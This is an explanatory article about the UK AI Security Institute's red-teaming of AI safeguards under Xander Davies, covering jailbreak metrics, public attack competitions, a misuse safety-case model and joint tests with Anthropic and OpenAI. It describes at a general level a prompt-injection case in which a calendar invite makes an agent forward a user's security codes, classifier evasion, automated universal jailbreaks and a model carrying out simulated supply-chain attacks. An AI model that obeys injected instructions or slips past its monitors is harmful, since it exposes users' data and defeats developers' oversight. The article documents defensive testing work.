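# The UK AI Security Institute's Safeguards Analysis team under Xander Davies

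## The team, its leader and its task

The Safeguards Analysis team is part of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Its researchers attack the protections on leading AI models to learn how much effort it takes to get past them. Xander Davies, an American computer scientist, founded the team. It now belongs to AISI's Red Team, named after red-teaming, which means testing a system by acting as an attacker.

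AISI began as the Foundation Model Taskforce and became the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, according to the government's biography page *Nate Burnikell*. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) dates its present name to 14 February 2025. AISI said the new name would reflect its focus on serious risks with security implications, SC Media UK reported in *AI Safety Institute Takes New Name to Include Security*. AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the Prime Minister broke up that department and assigned the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

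The leadership is new too. Adam Beaumont, from the intelligence agency GCHQ, had replaced the founding director, Oliver Ilott, as Transformer reported in *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. In August 2026 Beaumont returned to GCHQ and Henry de Zoete, a government adviser who had helped to set AISI up, became director. Nate Burnikell was then chief strategy officer, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). By 30 November AISI was calling both de Zoete and Burnikell its Directors, in the heading of their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, stepped back at the end of September and became Vice-Chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

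In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute said it had £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. But it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, pointed out that the institute depends on developers' goodwill, so a company unhappy with the team's findings could stop sharing.

### Safeguards and how people get past them

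In *Safeguards in 2025+*, a talk on his team's plans, Davies (2025) defined safeguards as technical controls that model providers use to reduce risk, especially from attacks specific to AI. He set aside the security measures that stop thieves from copying a model's files.

Suppose a publisher runs a chatbot for readers of a detective series and trains the model to decline when someone asks who the murderer is. This refusal training is a safeguard. A reader may still write an input that gets the model to name the murderer, which is called a jailbreak. Some jailbreaks might reveal the ending of only one novel, but one that works for every novel in the series, whatever the question, is a universal jailbreak, and the reader can reuse it instead of finding a new one each time.

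The publisher can add a safeguard classifier, a separate AI model that monitors the conversation and blocks or flags any message that gives an ending away. A reader who talks the chatbot into answering still has to get the answer past the classifier. The publisher can also close the accounts of readers whose conversations repeatedly trigger the classifier.

These measures form layers, and an attacker has to beat all of them. If refusal training lets through one attempt in ten, the classifier misses one in ten, and the two fail independently, one attempt in a hundred succeeds. But real attackers notice what gets blocked and adjust, so the failures are not independent. Someone who finds an input that beats both layers can also reuse it. Account bans help because finding a jailbreak usually takes many failed attempts, each of which the developer can notice.

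Large developers took up the layered approach in 2025. Anthropic used it to guard its Claude 4 Opus model, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI had pledged to do the same soon, according to the abstract of a paper by Ian McKenzie, Davies and others. The paper appears on Davies's profile page at OATML, an Oxford machine-learning group.

Layers of safeguards can also block harmless messages. A classifier that blocks every message containing the murderer's name also stops readers from discussing him as a character. Researchers call this over-refusal, and it is one reason a developer can't make the safeguards as strict as possible.

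### From Safeguards Analysis to the Red Team

Late in 2025 AISI was still recruiting under the old name. Its job advertisement *Research Scientist* (2025) was for a "Safeguard Analysis Team" that evaluated the protections on current models and researched better ones. By mid-2026 AISI had a Red Team with subteams for misuse, alignment and control, according to its open call for applicants, *Expression of Interest*. The misuse subteam continues the original work of stress-testing safeguards, looking for new kinds of attack and building tools that automate attacks. The Red Team's remit now also includes testing models for misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving their developers or sabotaging research, and testing the measures meant to contain it. AISI now files posts from as early as February 2025 under "Red Team" on its research page, which makes the older team hard to trace there.

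The misuse subteam shares its findings with AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and with UK officials and other governments. The companies can use the findings to repair their safeguards, and governments can use them to make policy. The New York Times reported in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies.

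The same profile describes four experts at AISI's offices on Parliament Square trying to get instructions for a biological weapon from a chatbot on a Tuesday in the spring of 2026. The chatbot refused at first but eventually provided them. The newspaper agreed not to name the model. By then, AISI's staff had found major gaps in every leading model they had tested.

### Davies and his colleagues

As a computer science student at Harvard, Davies started and ran the Harvard AI Safety Team. He then joined AISI's founding team and set up Safeguards Analysis. Since 2024 he has also been a doctoral student at Oxford, where Yarin Gal and Sadie Creese supervise him. He was 25 when The New York Times profiled the institute in May 2026.

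Xander Davies was still leading the AI Security Institute's misuse work as of September 2026, jointly with Eric Winsor. The newest dated source, the institute's job advertisement *Misuse Red Team*, has a deadline of 30 September 2026 and names both men as the current leaders. Davies's earlier OATML profile says he "founded and led" the team, and the past tense could suggest that he has moved on. He may also have a wider job. *UKAISI Red-Team*, an undated page from MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs researchers with mentors, describes him as leading the whole Red Teaming group, though it also gives his title as "Safeguards Team Lead". He could be running the larger group while sharing the running of one subteam, but AISI's advertisements don't make this clear.

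MATS lists five of his colleagues, all at AISI. Winsor, who trained as a computer engineer at the University of Michigan, works on adversarial testing of safeguards. Alexandra Souly has helped test models' misuse safeguards and alignment before release. She also worked on AgentHarm, a public set of harmful tasks used to measure whether AI agents refuse them. She is the first author of a large study of data poisoning, the planting of malicious documents in a model's training data. Giorgi Giglemiani previously researched the inner workings of language models and co-wrote *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, the team's 2026 paper on automated attacks against safeguard classifiers.

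The group's work now extends well beyond misuse, as the roles of the other two show. Robert Kirk used to evaluate misuse safeguards, particularly for models that anyone can download, and is now acting lead of the alignment subteam. Asa Cooper Stickland tests control measures, which are meant to keep a model from doing harm even if its aims are bad.

Two senior researchers, AISI's chief scientist Geoffrey Irving and Davies's Oxford supervisor Gal, advised the team when it was called Safeguards Analysis. AISI still listed Irving as chief scientist in mid-2026. Irving and Gal also co-authored *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* with Davies, Giglemiani, Winsor and Edmund Lau. The government team and the Oxford group therefore overlap, at least on paper, and much of AISI's published work on safeguards also appears in OATML's list of publications.

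Apart from government, the university and the AI developers, the team's most regular partner is Gray Swan, an AI security company. Pay at AISI is modest for the field. In 2026 the institute offered between £65,000 and £145,000 for posts on the misuse subteam.

### The priorities of February 2025

Davies set out the team's direction in a short talk dated 8 February 2025, six days before the institute changed its name. He began by saying that in 2024 his team had spent much of its time testing how difficult it was to extract harmful information from models, and that it wasn't very difficult. Attackers had a clear advantage, but the stakes were fairly low because most of the information they could extract was not especially dangerous.

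Developers were about to put more capable systems into riskier settings, and Davies predicted much stronger defences and much more sophisticated attackers. He cited Anthropic's results with Constitutional Classifiers, the company's version of safeguard classifiers, as early evidence of stronger defences. Anthropic had set attackers a series of levels to pass, and the number of successes fell quickly from one level to the next. Davies added that the system was not yet deployed, and guessed that cost might be the reason.

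His main goals were to make closed models harder to misuse and to protect agents from attacks by third parties. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and people reach it through an app or a programming interface. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and alter them. The developer can't ban someone who runs a downloaded copy or force them to use a classifier, and that person can train the refusals away. Strong open-weight models already existed when Davies spoke, which raises the question of why closed models should be guarded if a malicious user can download an open one.

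He answered that the team was trying to "preserve a gap between defensive and malicious use." As long as the most capable models are closed and well guarded, people who defend computer networks or prepare for biological threats can work with better tools than attackers have. Society also gets some time to prepare before the same abilities become freely available.

This is an argument for delay, and it depends on closed models staying ahead of open ones in the abilities that matter for harm. Davies gave no estimate of how long a lead to expect. If an open-weight model has already caught up, safeguards on its closed rival do little to stop anyone who can run the open one. Otherwise the argument seems sound, and it doesn't require safeguards to hold forever.

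Davies didn't think they would. He thought it "probably will be too hard to prevent jailbreaks forever," and that it was more tractable to make sure a jailbreak doesn't keep working. A developer who learns of one can respond quickly and train the model against it. In the detective novel example, the publisher accepts that some reader will eventually find a way to get at the endings, and focuses on blocking it before it spreads.

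Davies also wanted the protections to add little friction for users and need little computing power, because AI is a competitive market and he wanted every developer to be able to adopt them. He thought that deciding which requests a model should refuse depended largely on expertise in each domain, such as biology or computer security.

Safeguards slow malicious users down. Davies also wanted to get new capabilities to defenders sooner, an idea he called differential access. He wanted to cover routes of attack other than conversation with the model too, such as data poisoning and the fine-tuning services that let customers train a company's model further. Work on those was at an earlier stage, and he suspected they might be harder to deal with than ordinary jailbreaks.

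Third-party attacks differ in that the harmful instruction comes from someone other than the user. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser, a calendar or an email account. In Davies's example, a user asks an agent to check a calendar that contains an invitation from an attacker. The agent abandons its task, looks for the user's Facebook security codes and forwards them. The example came from AgentDojo, a public test set, and no real user lost anything. The kind of refusal training described above does little against these attacks, because the user's request is innocent.

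Davies considered this field much less developed than work on jailbreaks. It first needed good benchmarks, but realistic ones take a lot of work to build because researchers have to construct mock websites and tools for the agent to use. Meanwhile, he advised developers to keep track of what their agents can do, because an agent that can forward security codes and is vulnerable to such attacks is already dangerous, whatever its benchmark scores.

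Davies mentioned two further goals only briefly. One was to make open-weight models harder to misuse, which he said was "seeming much more difficult." The other was to apply the team's techniques to AI control and alignment, where researchers also rely on AI monitors and need people who know how to attack them.

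## Measuring how strong a safeguard is

Davies predicted in February 2025 that defences would get much stronger. To check this, his team measures a safeguard's strength by time to jailbreak, which is how long an expert has to work to find a universal jailbreak. Counting which models the team can jailbreak doesn't help, because it has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, measured the time taken to find a strong jailbreak. A jailbreak counted as strong if it drew out forbidden answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

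### Ten minutes and seven hours

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a short conference talk, Davies (2025) compared two models released six months apart. His team got past the older model's safeguards in about 10 minutes but needed over seven hours for the newer model's, roughly 40 times as long. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the areas that developers defend most heavily. The Trends Report contains the same comparison, but AISI lists Davies among its contributors, so it isn't independent confirmation.

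Progress was much more uneven than that comparison suggests. On one model, the team needed about five hours to get past the safeguards against biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Developers often build a classifier for a single category of request and rely on refusal training for the rest. Biology may also be easier to safeguard, since AISI noted that blocking a category with few harmless uses annoys fewer legitimate users. Davies thought this unevenness explained why a company can report that its new model is very robust and, within days, people are posting toxic things they got it to say.

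The time the team needed to get past a model's safeguards also varied between developers, with some recent models taking about 30 minutes and others about five hours. AISI attributed the difference mainly to how much work each company had done on its defences and which of its models it chose to give the best defences.

Open-weight models did worst among the access types. FAR.AI, the AI safety organisation that published the talk, described them in its summary as 15 times easier to compromise than closed models. Their developers can't repair a weakness after release because they don't control the copies. AISI found that open-weight models were broken about as quickly as the poorly defended closed models, though it saw early promise in removing harmful material from the training data. It also put the capability gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, and in July 2026 it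 measured a gap of four to seven months in cyber skills. If those figures are right, guarding closed models gives defenders well under a year before open models have similar capabilities.

### Investment or intelligence

Davies concluded that safeguards had become stronger mainly because of companies' targeted efforts, such as building classifiers and training models to resist attacks. When he began this work, some people had expected smarter models to recognize attacks and refuse on their own.

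His evidence came from a public competition sponsored by AISI and several AI companies, which Gray Swan ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models from eight developers for a share of $171,800, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by researchers at Gray Swan and AISI. The models acted as agents with simulated tools in 44 scenarios, and contestants didn't know which model they faced. In one scenario the agent was a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and the contestant had to make it reveal someone else's. Automated judges scored the entries, and government experts ruled on appeals.

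Contestants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000, or about 3.4%, succeeded. They repeatedly got every model to break its rules, for every kind of misbehaviour on the list. Attacks hidden in third-party data, like the calendar invitation in Davies's earlier example, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks directly in conversation. The organisers then replayed 4,700 of the best attacks against 19 models, and most models broke nearly all the rules within 10 to 100 tries.

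A follow-up competition focused on attacks through third-party data. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The two competitions used different models, scenarios and ways of counting, so their success rates don't show a trend.

To see whether more capable models were more robust, AISI compared each model's robustness in the 2025 competition with its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. In a linear fit, GPQA scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

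More capable models did tend to be slightly more robust. The R² of 0.097 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31, but with only about 20 models, a standard calculation gives a plausible range from slightly below zero to about 0.65. The results therefore don't rule out that capability helps a fair amount. The competition also tested agents on a broad mix of rules, whereas the 40-fold gain concerned biological misuse. It didn't record what any company had spent on defence.

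Davies had better evidence from comparing different harms on one model. Attacks took about 30 times as long to succeed on biology as on the other harm. Dedicated safeguards can explain that difference, while general intelligence can't because it was the same in both tests. Some of the difference may be due to biology being easier to restrict.

Later results from FAR.AI also support him. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated that finding a universal jailbreak would cost an attacker about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where finding one would cost at least an estimated $14,000, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Differences in intelligence among the four flagship models seem very unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

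The same researchers compared Grok 4.5 with its predecessor, Grok 4.3. Expert-guided attacks produced 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas tested, Grok 4.5 did no better or did worse. A general rise in intelligence would probably have helped in all five areas. Anthropic, one of the companies whose models withstood the attacks, had doubled the number of people working on Fable 5's cyber safeguards in the month before launch, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

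Intelligence and investment aren't completely separate, though. One defence AISI credits for the progress is OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment, which trains a model to reason about safety rules before answering. This presumably works better in a model that reasons well. Davies's conclusion that intelligence has been a minor cause so far still seems right, but testing it directly would require figures for what each company spent.

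### What the hours leave out

Davies called time to jailbreak "a pretty rough metric" and said his team was working on better ones. Each of his comparisons uses very few models, which he didn't name. Another pair of models released six months apart might have shown a much smaller gain, or none.

The 10 minutes and the seven hours also measure different kinds of work. The team used an attack on the older model that was already public, so the 10 minutes leave out the time its inventor spent. The team had to invent an attack for the newer model, and the seven hours include that work. Anyone who later gets hold of the new attack can use it in minutes, until the developer fixes the weakness.

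The result also depends on who is attacking. AISI expected a novice to take far longer than its experts. Davies said his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress. With its earlier skills, the team might have needed much longer than seven hours for the newer model, so the 40-fold figure could understate how much the defences improved.

The testers' access matters for the same reason. A company may give trusted testers a helpful-only model, which has certain guardrails removed, or accounts that it won't ban. Testers with this access should finish sooner than an outsider. Davies didn't say what access his team had in these comparisons, so it's hard to estimate from the hours how much effort a criminal would need.

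Figures from different areas also can't be read as a single trend. The New York Times reported that in the spring of 2026 the team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The earlier seven-hour result was for biology, so the shorter time doesn't mean safeguards had weakened.

More importantly, the measurement omits how much harm the jailbreak makes possible. A jailbreak doesn't add to a model's knowledge, and AISI warned that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because the answers could be wrong or too technical for a novice to use.

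### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 two of Anthropic's models went offline for more than two weeks because of a disagreement about one jailbreak. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for selected partners. Amazon researchers then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

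The US government learned of Amazon's report and on 12 June imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It described the problem as a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak," according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. A senior official blamed the export controls on the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

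Anthropic argued that attackers had gained almost nothing. It reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but other researchers with access to Amazon's report could check it. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flagged more harmless coding requests. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

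Knowing how long Amazon's researchers had needed for the jailbreak wouldn't have settled the argument, because officials would still have had to work out what an attacker could do with the result. The industry had no agreed way to judge that, and Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from 0, for findings of no real consequence, to 4, for critical ones. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

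- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth is how many different targets or tasks it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little skill and effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain it.

The sum of the scores sets a minimum level. Assessors can raise it if they think it understates the danger, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop scoring and give the jailbreak a 0. Anthropic illustrated this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used software. A jailbreak would have been serious if it got a model to find Log4Shell before any other tool could, but the same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

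Time to jailbreak is closest to the scale's discoverability axis. AISI's team looks for universal jailbreaks, so breadth is high by definition, and the time taken doesn't measure capability gain. But the scale also has a weakness, because assessors have to know what every other available tool can do, and that changes every few months. By Anthropic's account of the Amazon finding, the finding's capability gain would be close to zero, a result that favors Anthropic, which published the scale.

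Safeguards against biological misuse have the same problem. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, found no agreed way to judge whether these safeguards work or to compare them between models. Its seven recommendations included that companies report how easily people can get past their safeguards and how often those safeguards block harmless requests. It also recommended separate results for each way a company offers a model, since the same model may have different protections on different platforms.

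### From test results to a claim about risk

A developer deciding whether to release a model has to judge whether its safeguards are good enough. Davies's team had published a procedure for this on 4 February 2025, which it summarised in AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. It has five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve and against whom. The detective publisher might require that no ordinary reader can use the chatbot to learn who the murderer is.
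2. List the safeguards, including those that keep people from using the system at all and those that keep the other protections effective over time.
3. Gather evidence that they work, for example by red-teaming, and have outsiders either collect it or check it.
4. Plan regular retests, because new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirement.

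A developer may know that its safeguards held for seven hours and still have no idea what that means for the risk. On 29 May 2025 AISI published one possible answer. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), which Davies co-wrote, presents a safety case for an imaginary developer. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given use.

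The imaginary developer starts with a set of harmful requests that experts consider representative. Each red-teamer tries to get them answered, and the developer plots how many requests that person has gotten answered against the time spent getting past the safeguards. The developer tells red-teamers when it would have banned their accounts and adds the time they would have lost, because actually banning them would slow the test down. It then combines the curves and extends them to estimate E(r), the extra time the safeguards impose on someone who wants r requests answered.

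Next comes the step from effort to risk. Suppose that someone using an unprotected assistant sends Q requests a week. Getting through r requests takes r/Q weeks and gives that person some probability of success, p_pre(r/Q). With safeguards, the person reaches the same probability later:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Many people will give up before then. If f(t) describes how long people are willing to spend, a is the number of attempts a year and D is the damage from each success, the expected damage per year is

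R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer works out the risk in a world with the protected assistant and in a world without any assistant. The difference is the risk that the assistant adds, and the developer releases the assistant only if the added risk is below a threshold chosen in advance.

This example uses invented numbers. Each year 100 people attempt a harmful project, and each success would do £10 million of damage. Half give up after four weeks and half after 12. Without an assistant, nobody succeeds in four weeks and 1% succeed in 12. With an unprotected assistant, the chance of success is zero for the first two weeks and then rises by one percentage point a week, to 2% at four weeks and 10% at 12.

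Now suppose the safeguards add two weeks of work for every week's worth of requests. In 12 weeks the patient half get only four weeks' worth of help, so 2% of them succeed. The impatient half get less than two weeks' worth, and all fail. The table shows this result and two variations.

| Case (all numbers invented) | Expected damage per year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | £5 million | none |
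| Assistant without safeguards | £60 million | £55 million |
| Safeguards add two weeks per week's worth of requests | £10 million | £5 million |
| Safeguards add one week per week's worth of requests | £20 million | £15 million |
| One universal jailbreak, found in seven hours, works for everything | about £58 million | about £53 million |

If the developer's threshold is £8 million of added damage, it can release the assistant in the third case but not in the fourth, where halving the extra work tripled the added damage.

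The last row is the most relevant to the team's headline figure of seven hours. That is a trivial delay for someone prepared to spend 12 weeks, so if every attacker could find a universal jailbreak as quickly as AISI's experts, the safeguards would do almost nothing. They help if novices need far longer than seven hours, if bans keep interrupting them, or if the developer patches each jailbreak before anyone can finish a project with it.

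Clymer and colleagues listed six assumptions behind their model. They conceded that some are false but argued that a developer can make all of them conservative, meaning that any error would overstate the risk. One assumption is that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. Another is that attackers send the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards, although a real attacker might concentrate on the few answers that matter most.

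The model also treats attempts as independent and their number as fixed. But if someone posts a universal jailbreak online, jailbreaking becomes easier for everyone at once, and more people may try. Clymer and colleagues therefore simulated what would happen if the safeguards stopped working overnight. In their illustrative run, the risk took three months to cross the threshold because harmful projects take time. A developer that noticed the problem and fixed it within a month would stay below the threshold. The three-month figure came from example settings and the one-month figure was arbitrary, so a real developer would have to justify its own figures.

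The red-teaming has to be realistic too. The requests must resemble what attackers would ask, and the red-teamers must be at least as capable and well equipped as the attackers in question, defined in the paper as novices with less than $30,000. For several of these claims, the only evidence in the example is "expert assessment." The paper describes its model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters, and the model may be most useful for showing developers which guesses their decisions depend on. The model also doesn't cover harms that take only a few requests or a few days, because the developer would have no time to respond.

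## Tests carried out with Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies

Much of what is publicly known about the team's work with companies comes from the companies. On 12 September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each described how AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had tested their systems. AISI published only a short notice that day, *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, and referred readers to the companies' websites for details. It said that the collaborations were voluntary and that its testers had benefited from non-public tools and information about the safeguards.

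### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's work with UK AISI and US CAISI began as consultations and turned into repeated testing. Both tested several versions of Constitutional Classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Anthropic didn't say which flaws AISI found and which CAISI found.

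The testers received prototypes of the safeguards before release. They could develop an attack on an unprotected model and adapt it to increasingly strong defences. Helpful-only models gave them a baseline for judging how useful a jailbroken answer was. Anthropic also gave them descriptions of its safeguards, a record of known weaknesses and its detailed rules on what to block. The testers could see the classifiers' scores in real time, so they could presumably tell how close a failed attempt had come to working. The two sides were in daily contact at critical moments.

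The government testers found flaws before and after Anthropic released the models. Some attacks got past early classifiers completely, and Anthropic patched the weaknesses they exploited. Others disguised harmful content so that the classifiers failed to recognize it, and Anthropic improved detection.

One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards. Anthropic could have blocked only that jailbreak, but it concluded that the design of its safeguards left room for a whole class of similar ones.

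The testers also built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic was still using that result to improve its safeguards in September 2025.

Anthropic had an interest in presenting the collaboration as a success, but it admitted that outsiders had found several universal jailbreaks against its main defence, which makes its account more credible. It didn't say how many flaws there were or how long attacks took before and after the restructuring, so readers can't tell how much the restructuring helped.

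### OpenAI's biological safeguards

AISI's work with OpenAI is easier to follow because OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes each body's work separately. In May 2025 AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. The work covered ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user, and the GPT-5 model. OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August.

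OpenAI again gave AISI prototypes, helpful-only models and internal policy guidance. It also let AISI read the reasoning of the AI monitors that check conversations for harmful content, turned off account bans, and switched off some protections so that testers could examine the others separately.

AISI attacked a prototype and OpenAI strengthened it in repeated rounds, with meetings about once a week. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product's engineering, corrected the way it enforced its policies and trained some classifiers further. It also used AISI's universal jailbreaks as a test set to measure whether its monitors were improving.

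Testing the whole product was especially useful. AISI found settings that allowed harmful material to enter or leave the system without triggering moderation. Tests of the classifier alone could have missed these settings, because a classifier can't block a message it never receives.

OpenAI reported that AISI judged the full system to have become substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags, so an ordinary attacker would probably lose their account before succeeding.

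That conclusion depends on how the bans work in practice. OpenAI didn't publish the number of flags or the number that leads to a ban, and a ban only slows down someone the company can recognize when they return. Still, counting flags is a sensible way to use a test in which nobody gets banned. The safety case that Davies co-wrote similarly adds the time an attacker would have lost to bans.

CAISI separately examined the security of ChatGPT Agent, with no reported involvement from AISI. It found two vulnerabilities that could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI's demonstration worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

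### Hacking safeguards in GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

In 2026 the published tests shifted from biology to hacking. The main sources are system cards, in which developers describe a new model's abilities, risks and safety tests.

For GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, OpenAI gave AISI a set of malicious hacking requests. AISI found a universal jailbreak that worked on all of them, including in long exchanges where the model acted as an agent. The jailbreak took six hours, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). AISI also reported it in its own evaluation, which is summarised in dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

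OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards. But the version it gave AISI to retest had a configuration problem, and AISI couldn't verify that the final safeguards worked. OpenAI released the model anyway. It reported that the final version blocked every confirmed high-severity hacking jailbreak from its other outside testing campaigns. That is some evidence of improvement, but OpenAI didn't say whether the jailbreak AISI had found still worked.

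AISI tested GPT-5.6, released in July, over several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours. Some of the jailbreaks got the model to complete long tasks such as finding software flaws and developing ways to exploit them. They also seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. A jailbreak that makes a model less competent is less useful to an attacker. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each reported jailbreak before launch, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

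OpenAI's own testing looked much more reassuring. The company used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, then tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of tasks based on real software vulnerabilities. When blocking was switched off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10% of tasks at first and on none after OpenAI made improvements.

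The final figure of zero applies to one attack that OpenAI had already studied. AISI kept finding new attacks, and its results are a better guide to what a skilled attacker with similar access could do.

Hacking may be harder to guard against than biological misuse, since security professionals need help with many of the same tasks as criminals. In OpenAI's difficult test cases, GPT-5.6's monitoring system caught 94.8% of the biological cases but only 80.6% of the hacking cases. The two sets of cases differ, so the gap is only suggestive.

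### Claude Fable 5 and the models that followed

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 9 June, includes AISI's own summary of its Claude Fable 5 test. Within a few hours, AISI's red-teamers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they had extended it to agent tasks, where the model sometimes carried out several harmful steps. They couldn't reliably get the model to complete a long task, and they were still working on the attack when Anthropic released it.

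AISI warned readers not to compare these times with its results for other models. The testing period was short, and the team had to adapt its methods to long agent tasks. The few hours for Fable 5 and the six hours for GPT-5.5 therefore don't show which model had better safeguards.

Anthropic had expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. The result was mixed by that standard, because single questions got through on the first day but complete long tasks didn't.

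Other testers had less success. By 5 June a public competition on similar safeguards had drawn about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimated at roughly 1,000 hours of work, but nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Contestants had to get the model through whole tasks and couldn't automate their attacks heavily, so their task was harder than getting answers to single questions. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, spent about five days on the automated attack that AISI's team had published in February 2026. It got answers to some single questions but found no universal jailbreak.

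On 30 June Anthropic wrote that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. AISI's team had found one for every system covered by its earlier claims, so Fable 5 may be the first exception, or AISI may not have finished testing it by then. Anthropic's two posts on Fable 5's safeguards after the export-control dispute contain no final result from AISI.

Both companies released stronger models in September 2026. Neither reported an AISI test in the part of its system card on jailbreak testing of safeguards against hacking or biological misuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 names Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and Gray Swan as the outside testers. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on the model and found no universal jailbreak.

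The gap matters more for GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI placed at the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest on its scale. By OpenAI's definition, a model at this level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human guidance. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's hacking jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship.

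Four private companies attacked Astra's safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, checked which biological requests the model refused. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, and the company took measures against them. Neither the card's account of jailbreak testing nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the summary published with the model, mentions AISI.

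This doesn't mean that AISI had lost access. The trade news site Forkast reported that AISI had tested Astra's own conduct and found that it carried out software supply chain attacks in simulations. Anthropic also included AISI's tests of hacking ability in its report on Claude Opus 5. AISI may have tested the newer safeguards privately too, since it keeps much of its research confidential. But AISI broke GPT-5.6's safeguards in every round, so without a published AISI result, whether Astra's safeguards would hold remains an important open question.

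### Other agreements and a way to report jailbreaks

AISI also made agreements with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and Microsoft in May 2026, but separate agreements can't cover everyone who might find a jailbreak.

In 2025 AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's authority on computer security, proposed adapting vulnerability disclosure to AI safeguards. In vulnerability disclosure, someone who finds a software flaw reports it privately, and the maker gets time to fix it before the details become public.

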